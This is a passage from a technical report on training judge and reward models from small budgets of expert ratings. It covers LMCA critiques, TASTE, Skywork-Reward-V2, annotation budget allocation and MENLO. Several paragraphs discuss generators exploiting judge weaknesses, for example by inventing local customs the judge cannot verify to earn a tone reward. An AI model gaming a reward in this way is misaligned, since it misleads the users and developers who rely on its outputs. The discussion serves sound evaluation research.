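Here μ is the expert's rating in digits and σ is the width of the curve. The second line is a soft cross-entropy, so called because the target q gives some probability to several digits. With σ set to 1 for illustration, a rating of 4.5 gives a target of 35% each on 4 and 5, 13% each on 3 and 6, and just under 2% each on 2 and 7. Three models with the same average then get very different losses:

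| Model's probabilities | Average | Squared error | Soft cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the target | 4.5 | 0 | 1.42 |
| 10% on every digit | 4.5 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 49% on 0, 49% on 9, the rest spread evenly | 4.5 | 0 | 5.99 |

Each training step changes the logit for digit k in proportion to q_k − p_k, so the changes stop when the two distributions match.

A bell-curve target suits ratings that could easily have come out slightly different. Four raters gave one critique of approval voting 0.27, 0.29, 0.35 and 0.35 overall, which round to the digits 2, 3, 3 and 3. With a hard label of 3, any probability on 2 counts as an error, whereas the bell curve for a 3 puts 24% on 2. The curve also keeps detail that rounding loses, since 0.30 and 0.35 both round to 3 but have curves with different centres. Because the best fit is spread out, training doesn't push the probabilities towards 0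 and 1, as it can with hard labels once a model fits them all.

The bell curve distorts ratings near the ends of the scale. If the expert gives a 0, only half the curve fits on the scale, and with σ = 1 the target averages 0.52 of a digit, or about 0.06 on the experts' scale. This preserves the ranking of critiques but squeezes the scores together. A narrower curve at the ends would reduce the distortion and might also better reflect the experts' uncertainty, because the LMCA raters found ratings between about 0.2 and 0.8 harder to determine precisely than ratings near 0 or 1.

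Training changed only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small add-on to the model, and left the original weights frozen. For each weight matrix W that it adapts, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. At rank 16, the setting used here, a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix needs 160,000 new numbers, compared with 25 million for full retraining. The adapter can adjust how the model uses what it learned in earlier training, but a few hundred ratings are less likely to overwrite that learning than they would be with full retraining. An adapter for a model this size still has far more adjustable numbers than there are ratings, so it can memorise the ratings.

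### The trained judge on held-out critiques

The main test compares critiques of the same position. The error for a pair of critiques is zero if the judge ranks them in the same order as the expert, and the gap between the expert's ratings if it reverses them, so reversing a 0.45 and a 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02. Averaging over pairs and then over positions gives the ranking error, which was 0.173 for random ratings on the first version of LMCA. Cooper and colleagues prefer ranking error to squared error, which favours judges that stay near the middle. On squared error, only a few of the strongest models beat a constant guess of the average rating, which is a little over 0.3.

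Before training, Qwen was almost as accurate when its rating was read from the digits as when it reasoned in text, with ranking errors of 0.108 and 0.100. The researchers then split the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways and trained Qwen for three passes on each split. The error fell in all five. The trained judge closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both Claude models reasoned at length and had their ratings averaged over three attempts.

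Three passes over the training data were too few. On one of the five divisions, three passes over 343 critiques lowered the error from 0.111 to 0.076, while twelve passes over 262 critiques lowered it to 0.053. The longer run fitted the training ratings almost perfectly, which usually suggests memorisation, yet the judge was better on critiques outside its training set. The researchers tried twelve passes on one division only.

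Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the expert had rated 58 model-written critiques at 0.1 or lower. The untrained model scored 29% of them at 0.9 or higher, and the trained model scored none of them that high. For human-written critiques that the expert had rated as low, the share fell from 10% to zero. The untrained model may have given high scores to fluent prose even when the argument was bad. But the choice of critiques probably exaggerates the untrained model's weakness, because the LMCA researchers deliberately included some that other judge models had overrated.

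A surrogate could also do well on LMCA by learning to recognise who wrote each critique, because the model-written critiques in the dataset are mostly weak and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. To test for this, the researchers reworded the critiques, and the trained judge kept its advantage. That rules out memorised phrasing, but rewording can preserve length and structure, which could still reveal the author. A stricter test would measure the ranking error separately among model-written critiques and among human-written ones.

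### Before the judge could serve as a reward

The researchers have used the judge only as an evaluator. They describe optimising a generator against it as a natural next step, and they expect the generator to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

A reward for this task would have to distinguish good critiques from excellent ones, because a generator that improves soon stops writing the obviously bad ones. The evidence for the judge is weakest for this distinction, since few positions in the first version of LMCA had a good spread of strong and weak critiques, and the gains came mainly at the bottom of the scale. Some model-written critiques also open with a correct point but then reveal a misunderstanding when they elaborate on it. The experts disagreed about how much credit the opening deserves. If the judge gives it a lot of credit, fine-tuning could produce critiques that start well but add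 little of value afterward.

Selecting among sampled critiques is an easy way to look for such problems before any fine-tuning. A generator could write 64 critiques of each of several new positions, and experts could rate the judge's favourite among the first 4, the first 16 and all 64 without knowing which set each favourite came from. If the judge's scores rise with the number of critiques but the experts' ratings don't, the judge is not ready to be used as a reward. A fine-tuned generator would need the same check.

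### A judge with 1.7 billion parameters

Much smaller models can also learn from limited ratings. In *More Human, More Efficient*, Wang and Lee (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to grade answers to 97 questions about the Singapore Prison Service's website. Seven small models answered each question, giving 679 answers, and expert annotators provided two sets of scores for each answer on six criteria, from −2 to 2. The judge is quantised, storing each weight in 4 bits, so its weights take up less than a gigabyte and it runs on one consumer graphics card.

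The model learned to write the six scores as text after the answer, with ordinary cross-entropy as the loss. Wang and Lee kept both annotators' scores as labels instead of forcing agreement, which can work like a soft target. If one annotator scores an answer 1 and the other scores it 2, the loss is lowest when the model gives each score a probability of 50%. To discourage memorisation, they also reworded the instructions, shuffled the order of question, context and answer, and hid random words.

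The small judge's agreement with the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.577. The best of the GPT models Wang and Lee tried, GPT-5 mini with no examples, reached 0.246, and training without the rewording and shuffling reached at most 0.438. These figures probably overstate the small judge's performance, because Wang and Lee split the data into training and test sets after making the altered copies, so versions of the same answer could land in both. They could check this by holding out whole questions before making any copies.

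### Disagreement as a ceiling

A surrogate's measured accuracy also depends on the quality of the ratings it is tested against. To estimate this, four people independently rated 52 LMCA critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours and revised their ratings. On an error measure covering all the criteria, Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 away from the final average, and 0.077 away after she rechecked most of them on her own. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.169 away.

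Cooper and colleagues calculated that a judge whose ratings exactly matched the final averages would still have an error of about 0.126 against Cooper's first ratings. For the enlarged dataset, they estimate that the best possible judge would score about 85 out of 100. Epoch AI explains that this score is the correlation between the judge's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100.

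If each rating is the critique's true quality plus independent noise, a perfect judge's correlation with the ratings is the square root of the share of their variance that comes from quality. A ceiling of 0.85 would then mean that about 72% of the variance comes from quality and about 28% from noise. Averaging two such ratings for every test critique would raise the ceiling to about 0.92 without any change to the surrogate.

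The noise may not be independent, though. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. If she consistently rates vague writing harshly, a surrogate trained on her ratings can learn to do the same, and this will count as accuracy when it is tested on her held-out ratings. Its accuracy could then exceed a ceiling estimated from agreement between different people. Testing it against another expert's ratings of the same held-out critiques would show how much of its accuracy is specific to her.

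### TASTE and the judgement of research proposals

Experts agree much less about which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

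Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% overall afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for revised judgements that the researcher made with strong reported confidence, at 68%. Keeping only pairs of proposals that the researcher had scored at least two points apart raised it to about 80%. The final benchmark applies both filters and contains 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate human accuracy on it at 77%, by drawing a score for each proposal at random from the two researchers in the other discussion pair. On the 50 pairs of proposals where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

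Filtering raises the ceiling on accuracy by removing the cases on which experts disagree or are unsure. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a surrogate used as a reward has to score every proposal, including those the filter would remove. High accuracy on the clear cases would be weak evidence that it scores the rest accurately.

Based on recordings of the discussions, 37% of the researchers' disagreements came from misreadings, confusing text, unclear prompts and ignorance of earlier work. More care or a better-matched expert could fix many of those. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work, or different weights on importance, tractability and novelty. A surrogate that gives a single score can't match both researchers in such a case, so its developers have to decide whose judgement it should predict.

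Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, matched the researchers' choices on 60% of the 92 pairs. This is only narrowly better than chance, since random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. When both proposals answered the same prompt, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, although the rubric told them not to. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, despite being among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. None of these models had been trained on the researchers' ratings, so the results don't measure how much training on a few hundred ratings would help.

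## Skywork-Reward-V2 and the division of a labelling budget

A project that hires experts to rate outputs for a surrogate has at least two other uses for their time. Experts can write good answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the generator to imitate those answers. They can also rate outputs that the developers reserve for testing. Time spent on one of these tasks leaves less for the others, unless cheaper labels can replace some of the experts' work.

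### One hundred expert hours

Suppose a specialist has 100 hours to give. Assume that rating an output takes 10 minutes and writing a good answer takes 40. The first figure is close to what the conceptual reasoning experts needed for a short critique, and the second is a guess. Here are three ways to divide the time:

| Division | Ratings to fit the surrogate | Written answers | Ratings kept for testing |
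|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rating | 480 (80 hours) | none | 120 (20 hours) |
| Mixed | 300 (50 hours) | 45 (30 hours) | 120 (20 hours) |
| Mostly writing | 120 (20 hours) | 90 (60 hours) | 120 (20 hours) |

Cutting testing from twenty hours to five in the first division would add 90 training ratings, nearly a fifth more. At the rate of improvement in the OpenAI summarisation work, they would raise the surrogate's accuracy by only about 0.3%, though a surrogate with only a few hundred ratings may improve faster. The cut would also make the estimate of the surrogate's accuracy much less precise. If the surrogate predicts a yes/no label correctly about 80% of the time, 120 test ratings would give its accuracy to within about 7 percentage points, and 30 would give it to within about 14.

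The expert should spend half of the test hours after fine-tuning. The first 60 ratings, on outputs from the original generator, test the surrogate and give that generator an average score. The other 60, on outputs from the fine-tuned generator, show whether the surrogate still predicts the expert's ratings and whether the average has risen. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 on a five-level scale, a rise of less than about 0.36 of a level could easily be chance, so even this budget detects only fairly large improvements.

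Top-rated outputs can also replace some expert-written answers as training examples. If 10% of the 480 outputs in the first division earn the top rating, the generator can imitate those 48, which is more than the 45 answers an expert could write in 30 hours. But these outputs only teach the generator to produce its own best work more often, so expert-written answers are most useful where the generator never produces a good one.

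### Written answers or preferences

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) compared written answers with preference labels as training data in more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs. The runs covered summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics, with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. The labels came from existing datasets or from language models, so no expert took part. Below 1,000 examples, SFT on written answers alone did best. With larger budgets, it was better to use a larger share of preference labels. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them written answers, did about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them written answers.

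Using no SFT worked badly in mathematics. The original model often answered in a word or a phrase, and preference training (DPO) did not teach it to lay out its steps in the required format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on written solutions fixed this and improved results on analytical benchmarks by 15–20%.

A hundred expert hours produce a few hundred labels, and in that range SFT alone performed best. Two differences weaken this result as evidence for having experts write answers. Raghavendra and colleagues assigned a written answer and a preference the same cost in this comparison, whereas under the assumptions above one written answer takes as much expert time as four ratings. They also trained the generator directly on the preferences, without a surrogate. A surrogate fitted to 300 ratings can rank thousands of new pairs.

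Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, asked how much the exact division matters. They let r be the share of the budget spent on SFT and P(r) the resulting performance, and looked for all the shares that come close to the best one:

R_ε = { r : P(r) ≥ (1 − ε) · max P }

The tolerance is ε, so ε = 0.1 accepts any share that keeps at least 90% of the best performance. The experiments tested shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% on models with up to 14 billion parameters. At ε = 0.1, the acceptable shares covered 55–75% of the full range on most tasks. The mathematics experiments also varied the price of a written answer from one to ten times that of a preference, and the acceptable range generally widened as written answers became more expensive.

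This suggests that developers needn't search hard for the perfect division, but a score within 10% of the best can still lose much of the improvement from fine-tuning. If a generator scores 50 before fine-tuning and 60 with the best division, a score of 54 is within the tolerance but loses 6 of the 10 points gained.

Wang and colleagues recommend choosing a share by trying all five on the smallest model in a family and taking the middle of the acceptable range. In their tests, this choice stayed within a 5% tolerance on the larger model in 94.3% of cases. The procedure saves computation but not labels, which are the larger expense. They estimate that a human label costs $0.50 to $1.00 and the computation to train on it at most $0.0003. To try both 0% and 100% at the full budget, a developer needs a full set of written answers and a full set of preferences, which together take twice the budget.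 A team with few expert hours would have to run the trial on labels from another source, such as a stronger model, and hope that the best share is the same for the expert's labels.

Their main analysis also leaves out budgets below 5,000 examples, because results there were noisy and sometimes got worse with more data. So neither study shows whether the mixed division beats the others when there are only a few hundred labels. A sensible rule is to look at the generator's outputs first. If few of them have the right form, some hours should go to writing. If many are acceptable but uneven, rating is probably the better use of time.

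### How Skywork-Reward-V2 stretched its human labels

Another way to relieve the conflict is to use each human label to guide a large amount of machine labelling. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, on the largest scale of any case here. They trained eight surrogates with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters to predict which of two answers people prefer, and collected 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets. Most pairs already had labels, but many of the labels were poor.

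Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human labelling, including some of the paper's authors, who worked without pay. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to label and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total, at an estimated cost of $8,000 to $82,000.

The first stage ran for eight rounds. Language models first described each pair's type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer needed, and wrote a guideline for judging the pair. Annotators then corrected these descriptions and chose the better answer. They had to use a search engine to check facts, and they could consult language models but not let them decide.

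Liu and colleagues trained a surrogate on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones. They retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool for every pair it got wrong, but only one for a pair it got right with 90% confidence. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs by vote, using prompts that included similar human-labelled pairs.

The second stage involved no people. It used the best surrogate from the first stage and another surrogate trained only on human-verified labels. If the best surrogate agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair could stay unchanged. Language models judged the rest. A further check kept labels that matched the human-trained surrogate and at least one of the other two judges, the best surrogate and the language models. About 26 million pairs remained, or about 260 for each human label. When people checked a sample,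 they agreed with 86% of the labels the two surrogates had kept and 92% of those they had reversed.

In experiments on an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting data barely improved the surrogate. With checked pairs, 1.8% of the mixture (about 290,000 pairs) was enough for a surrogate with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. But the whole pipeline had already cleaned that mixture with help from all the human labels, so the result does not mean that 1.8% of the human work would have been enough.

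A version of the first stage without human guidance gives a better idea of what the annotators contributed. After eight rounds, its surrogate averaged 74.2 on the benchmarks, compared with 79.0 for the guided version. When the training data also included rejected pairs with their labels reversed, the unguided version scored 74.5 and the guided version 83.0. Without human guidance, the machine labels evidently contained errors that more machine labelling did not remove.

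Liu and colleagues also used the surrogates as proxy rewards to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which had averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning against their best-performing standard surrogate raised the average to 40.9, while an older Skywork surrogate more than three times as large raised it to 34.4. Language models grade these benchmarks, so the scores don't directly measure how much people would prefer the new outputs.

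### The same pipeline at expert prices

The paper includes a plan for a budget of $50,000, with human labels at $0.50 each, guided machine labels at $0.05 and automatic checks at $0.01. Half the budget goes to 50,000 human labels, and the other half to 500,000 guided machine labels and several million automatic checks. But the guided labels alone would cost $25,000, leaving no money for the checks. The budget would cover 50,000 human labels, 300,000 guided labels and a million automatic checks.

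Liu and colleagues advise collecting on the order of 100,000 human labels. If the labels come from experts who charge $150 an hour and need 10 minutes per rating, each rating costs $25, and the full set would cost $2.5 million and take about eight years of one expert's working time. A budget of $25,000 would buy 1,000 ratings.

Skywork's annotators also did a different job from an expert's, and a company can train more of them when it needs to. They concentrated on objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they could not decide. For pairs that needed specialist knowledge the annotators lacked, Liu and colleagues considered language models with search tools the only practical choice short of paying for experts. In medicine or research, those are the pairs a developer would hire an expert to judge.

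The part of Skywork-Reward-V2 that carries over to a small budget is its use of expert labels as examples for a machine judge. Liu and colleagues relabelled their human-verified pairs in several ways. Language models alone matched the original label on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and similar labelled pairs in the prompt, agreement rose to 93% and 84%. A developer with 300 expert ratings could show a judge the few most similar ones each time it rates a new output. This should work well if the judge can nearly make the judgement already and mainly needs to learn the expert's standards. It is less promising for tasks like judging the research proposals in TASTE, where the best model was only narrowly better than chance.

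### When cheap feedback reduces the need for experts

*When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who has many preferences from a cheap rater and a few from an expert. Training the generator on both sets mixed together would mostly teach it the cheap rater's preferences, because they far outnumber the expert's. In the proposed method, the generator first learns from the cheap rater's preferences, and then a small added component, the adapter, learns from the expert's preferences how to correct the result. Zhu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this lowers the number of expert preferences needed.

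Their example is a student doctor and an experienced one. Let π̃(x) be the distribution of answers the student would give to patient x, π†(x) the experienced doctor's distribution, and d a distance between distributions. The most important condition is that for some fixed number L, any two patients satisfy

d(π†(x₁), π†(x₂)) ≤ L · d(π̃(x₁), π̃(x₂))

If the student treats two patients identically, the right-hand side is zero, so the experienced doctor must treat them identically too. The student may give the wrong treatment, but has to group the patients correctly.

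There are two other conditions. First, the student must give every distribution of answers that the expert gives, even if the student gives it to the wrong patient. Second, a small number of quantities, D, must be enough to describe all these distributions. This is plausible in medicine, since sound medical advice is a tiny fraction of all possible text.

Zhu and colleagues give a version of the example in which the conditions hold. Two university students in their twenties complain of morning headaches. The student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers. The experienced doctor orders a blood test, because morning headaches can be a sign of a tumour. Both doctors see the two students as the same kind of case, and a teacher with fever and back pain as a different kind. A few expert labels can then teach the adapter to replace painkillers with a blood test for the first kind.

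Zhu and colleagues would not expect the conditions to hold for crowd workers with no medical background. Suppose such workers recommend painkillers for every headache, while the doctor orders a test only for headaches in the morning. The workers then give the same answer for a morning and an evening headache where the doctor gives different ones, so no value of L satisfies the inequality. The adapter receives the same input in both cases and cannot produce two different outputs, however many more labels the same workers provide.

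When the conditions do hold, the number of expert preferences that is enough to guarantee an error of at most ε grows roughly as (1/ε²) · (c/ε)^D, where c is a constant. Without the cheap feedback, the exponent D is replaced by the dimension of a general-purpose representation of the prompts, which is much larger. Halving the error multiplies the number of preferences by 32 if the exponent is 3, and by more than four million if it is 20, because the factor is 4 · 2^D.

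These are worst-case guarantees, and real models often learn from far fewer examples than the formulas imply. The comparison also assumes that there was enough cheap data to learn the first part perfectly. The demonstration on Zhu and colleagues' conference poster uses a toy problem in which the cheap rater is a more hesitant version of the expert. If the expert would choose among three answers with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the cheap rater would choose among them with probabilities of about 49%, 31% and 20%. Correcting for this difference takes a single number, but few real raters differ from experts in such a simple way.

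The main condition suggests a test that takes about five hours. A developer can have the expert rate 30 outputs that the cheap rater scored the same, at 10 minutes each. If the ratings vary much more than the expert's ratings of a single output would between readings, the cheap score is missing something the expert cares about, and the surrogate will have to learn it from expert labels alone.

### Which outputs to send, and how carefully to rate them

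Developers can also save expert time by sending only the hard items to experts. *Selective Annotation via Data Allocation* (2024) describes a method called SANT, which trains a small network to estimate how likely a model is to mislabel each item. SANT multiplies this estimate by a score for how much the model would learn from the item, and sends the items with the highest product to the expert. The tests used the known labels of three existing datasets in place of experts. SANT beat the best rival method by 0.5% on the sentiment of film reviews, 4.9% on filling gaps in a knowledge graph and 4.5% on tagging scientific papers.

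SANT's aim was to label a fixed collection correctly, so an expert's label was useful even if it corrected only one item. A surrogate has to score outputs that the generator has not written yet, so it matters more how much each label improves its scores on other outputs. The section on clinical notes covers how to choose outputs that expose a surrogate's errors. Items that are hard for a model can also be hard for the expert, as many of the TASTE proposals were, and ratings of such items may be mostly noise.

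PivotTrace, a newer method, allows for this. According to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), it uses the model's uncertainty in its reasoning to decide whether to send an example to an annotator, train on it without a human label, or drop it. The survey reviews 301 studies on running reinforcement learning for language models, but on how to divide an annotation budget it cites only PivotTrace and the work by Wang and colleagues. Whatever method chooses the training items, the test ratings should come from a random sample, because a test made up of hard items is a poor measure of the generator's average output.

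Anyone dividing a labelling budget must also decide how long an expert should spend on each rating. In one Skywork experiment, annotators who saw only the prompt and the two answers raised the surrogate's benchmark average by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also saw the machine-written descriptions and guidelines, and 3.2 points with search engines and other tools. Better labels clearly helped, but they probably also took longer, so the experiment does not show how best to use a fixed number of hours.

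In ten hours, experts can give 60 ratings at 10 minutes each or 200 at 3 minutes each. If their errors are random, the effect of those errors on the surrogate shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of ratings, so the quick ratings are better if their error variance is less than about 3.3 times that of the careful ones. For training, 200 outputs rated once are better than 100 rated twice, because the noise has about the same effect and the surrogate learns from more varied outputs. Second ratings are more useful in the test set, where they measure how closely experts agree.

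Quick ratings lose this advantage when their errors are consistently in the same direction. If haste was part of the reason OpenAI's labellers favoured copied summaries, more quick labels would have taught the surrogate the same preference. Experts can check for this bias by rating about 20 outputs twice, once quickly and once carefully. If the quick scores are consistently higher than the careful scores for one kind of output, such as long or fluent ones, the careful ratings are worth the extra time.

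The best balance may shift towards careful ratings as models improve. An older essay, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argued that if larger models learn more from each label, the best strategy may be to collect far fewer labels and spend much more on each. The conceptual reasoning judge is a promising example, since it improved considerably after training on a few hundred carefully rated critiques. However, its developers did not test the idea directly by comparing these with a larger set of quicker ratings.

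## MENLO, from human ratings in 47 languages to a fine-tuned model

In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues at Meta (2025) collected ratings from native speakers of 47 language varieties and trained judges to predict them. They then fine-tuned a small model using one of the judges as the reward. The Skywork team had only language models grade its fine-tuned generator, but the Meta team also had native speakers compare the model's answers from before and after fine-tuning.

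### Ratings from native speakers

MENLO evaluates whether a response reads as if a native speaker wrote it, using ratings on four dimensions. Fluency covers grammar, word choice and coherence. Tone is whether the response is helpful, engaging and fair. Localised tone is how well it fits the region's expressions and manners, for example when a guest asks for a second helping at a family gathering. Localised factuality is whether it is correct and complete about local matters, such as how people prepare for a holiday. Each prompt tests one dimension, so a response gets a single rating instead of a multi-label score like MedGUIDE's.

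Native speakers translated the prompts from English templates and filled in local names and places. Models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick then wrote two responses to each prompt, which gave 6,423 pairs. At least three native speakers rated every pair, scoring each response from 1 to 5 against a written rubric. Whitehouse and colleagues report more than 450 annotators in a conference poster. An outside company supplied most of them. For 43 of the language varieties, the team also hired an expert, who had to pass a language interview and a practice test. The label was the expert's rating if there was one, and otherwise the average of the other ratings.

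Agreement between annotators was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84. The researchers had rewritten the prompts and guidelines after a pilot in which they could not agree reliably on localised tone, even in languages they spoke themselves. In the final data, about a fifth of the pairs of ratings that native speakers gave the same response were still at least two levels apart on the five-level scale.

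### Scoring two responses side by side

A judge can score each response alone or see both responses to a prompt before scoring them. Whitehouse and colleagues tried both with eight untrained models. In the side-by-side version, the judge still gave each response its own score from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the scores to determine whether the first response had won, lost or tied.

All eight models predicted the outcome more accurately when they saw both responses together than when they scored each one separately. Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, improved from 41% of pairs correct to 57%, and GPT-4.1 improved from 42% to 59%. Random guessing among three outcomes would be right about a third of the time. Adding three graded examples to the prompt hardly improved the predictions from separate scores.

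The second response probably helps because it gives the judge something to compare the first with. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score chatbot answers one at a time from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 values and gave both answers the same score in 60% of pairs. When asked which answer was better, it declared a tie in only 4%. On pairs where the separate scores had tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, direct comparison picked that answer 79% of the time, so GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its separate scores did not show.

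These differences matter in fine-tuning because GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt. When GPT-5 scored each answer separately, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels over all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from recognising which prompts tended to get good answers, and GRPO subtracts that out. Direct comparison does not always work better, though. In a stricter test, with four answers per prompt and a count of the tokens used, Landesberg found that comparing every pair did worse than scoring separately.

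Side-by-side judging can also be easier to mislead than separate scoring. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave the weaker answers irrelevant features that a judge favored. This reversed about 35% of preferences between two answers, compared with 9% for absolute scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two small GPT models picked winners even when their separate scores for the answers differed by an average of less than 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, and that the winner often changed when the comparison was repeated. MENLO's judges may be less prone to this, since they could give both responses the same score.

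### Training the judges

Whitehouse and colleagues set aside 1,766 pairs for testing and used the rest, roughly 4,700, for training and validation. They put all translations of a prompt in the same set so that a judge could not do well on the test by memorizing the same prompt in another language during training.

They trained two models, Qwen3-4B and the much larger Llama 4 Scout. In the supervised version, the judge learned to output the two scores directly, with cross-entropy as the loss. In the reinforcement learning version, it wrote out its reasoning first and then earned a reward for its scores:

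R = Σᵢ max(1[sᵢ = gᵢ], 0.5 · 1[|sᵢ − gᵢ| = 1]) + 1[sign(s_A − s_B) = sign(g_A − g_B)]

Here i runs over the responses A and B, s is the judge's score and g is the human label. The expression 1[…] is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. A judge gets a full point for each exact score, half a point for a score one level off, and another point for the right outcome. Smaller terms penalise missing scores and bad formatting. If people rated the responses 4 and 3, a judge that gives 4 and 4 earns 1.5. A judge that gives 5 and 4 earns 2 because it gets the order right, even though neither score is exact.

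The point for the outcome was essential. Adding the half points without it lowered Qwen's accuracy on outcomes from 58% to 51%, probably because the judge could then safely give both responses a 4. With both kinds of point, accuracy was 60%. The training data also contained every pair in both orders, as in *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), to stop the judge from favouring whichever response came first.

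Reinforcement learning raised Qwen's accuracy on outcomes from 57% to 60% and Llama's from 56% to 63%. Supervised training also raised Llama's accuracy, to 60%, but lowered Qwen's to 54%. Qwen normally reasons before it answers, and supervised training taught it to skip that step.

Training on ratings in one language did not help much with the others. Qwen trained only on English was 56% accurate across all languages, slightly below the untrained model. Four of the 47 varieties are English, so this judge probably had fewer than 400 training pairs, and the small sample may explain the result as much as the language does.

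### How close the judges came to people

Whitehouse and colleagues describe their best judge as on par with human annotators. Trained versions of Qwen and Llama reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 and 0.90, above the 0.84 between annotators. But the untrained Qwen model also scored 0.84 when it rated responses side by side. When it rated them separately, it still scored 0.81, though it got only 41% of outcomes right. Such different judges have such similar alphas that the measure is weak evidence that any of them matches a person.

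The comparison also favours the judges, because many of their target labels were averages of several people's ratings, which are less noisy than one person's. A fairer test would compare both one annotator's ratings and the judge's ratings with the average of the other annotators' ratings.

The trained Qwen judge, which later supplied the reward, gave exactly the right score to 47% of responses. Its accuracy on outcomes ranged from 82% for Turkish to 38% for Bengali. Each language variety had only about 38 test pairs, so the accuracy for a typical variety could be off by 16 percentage points in either direction.

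### From paired scores to a reward

The generator was another copy of Qwen3-4B. For each of 3,000 MENLO prompts, it wrote eight responses, which the researchers combined into pairs for the trained Qwen judge to score. A response's reward was its average score over all its comparisons:

r(yᵢ) = (1/7) Σ_{j≠i} s(yᵢ | yⱼ)

Here s(yᵢ | yⱼ) is the score the judge gives response i when comparing it with response j. A response that gets a 4 in five comparisons and a 3 in the other two has a reward of 26/7, or 3.71. Averaging produces a finer scale than the original five levels, so ties are less common. The researchers then fine-tuned the generator on these rewards with GRPO.

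This reward needs many more calls to the judge than separate scoring. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so one pass through the 3,000 prompts takes 84,000 comparisons, while separate scoring would take 24,000 calls. The number of pairs grows with the square of the group size, so 64 outputs per prompt, as in DeepSeekMath, would form 2,016 pairs.

Progress is also hard to measure from the average reward. The judge sees each response next to others from the same generator, and as the generator improves, those others improve too, so the judge may score a response lower than it would have next to the old ones. Tracking improvement requires a comparison with a fixed set of responses, such as those from the original model.

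### The missing check on local facts

Whitehouse and colleagues left localised factuality out of both the fine-tuning and the evaluation because their judges were poor at it. The untrained Qwen judge got 43% of outcomes right on this dimension, and training on all four dimensions lowered that to 39%. GPT-4.1 got 38%. Missing knowledge is a more likely cause than noisy ratings, since annotators agreed on this dimension as closely as on the others. For example, one Hebrew prompt asks how to get from the airport to the Tel Aviv Hilton by public transport, and a judge can't grade the answer without information about the routes. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest giving judges search and other tools.

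Leaving out an unreliable score is better than training on it, but then the reward doesn't reliably check the generator's local facts. The reward for localised tone favours responses with culturally relevant detail. A generator could earn it by mentioning a real custom or an invented one, because this judge often couldn't tell them apart. Some of the tone rubrics include accuracy, but the judge would have the same difficulty scoring it.

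If fine-tuning made the model invent more local detail, the published results would not show it. The test set contains 368 prompts on localised factuality, about 80 of them in the ten languages that people later rated. An inexpensive way to find out would be to have native speakers rate the old and new models' answers to those 80 prompts.

### The gain according to judges and people

The researchers did not use the reward judge in the evaluation because the generator had been fine-tuned directly on that judge's scores. The closest substitute was the Llama 4 Scout judge, which was trained on the same human ratings. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1, which were not trained on those ratings, also graded the responses, and native speakers rated the responses written in ten widely used languages.

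| Grader | Languages | Average before | Average after | Gain | New model won | Old model won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama judge | 47 | 3.01 | 3.79 | 0.78 | 64% | 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47 | 3.44 | 4.29 | 0.85 | 72% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47 | 3.21 | 4.37 | 1.16 | 78% | 11% |
| Trained Llama judge | 10 | 3.36 | 4.22 | 0.86 | 70% | 10% |
| People | 10 | 3.31 | 3.67 | 0.36 | 56% | 35% |

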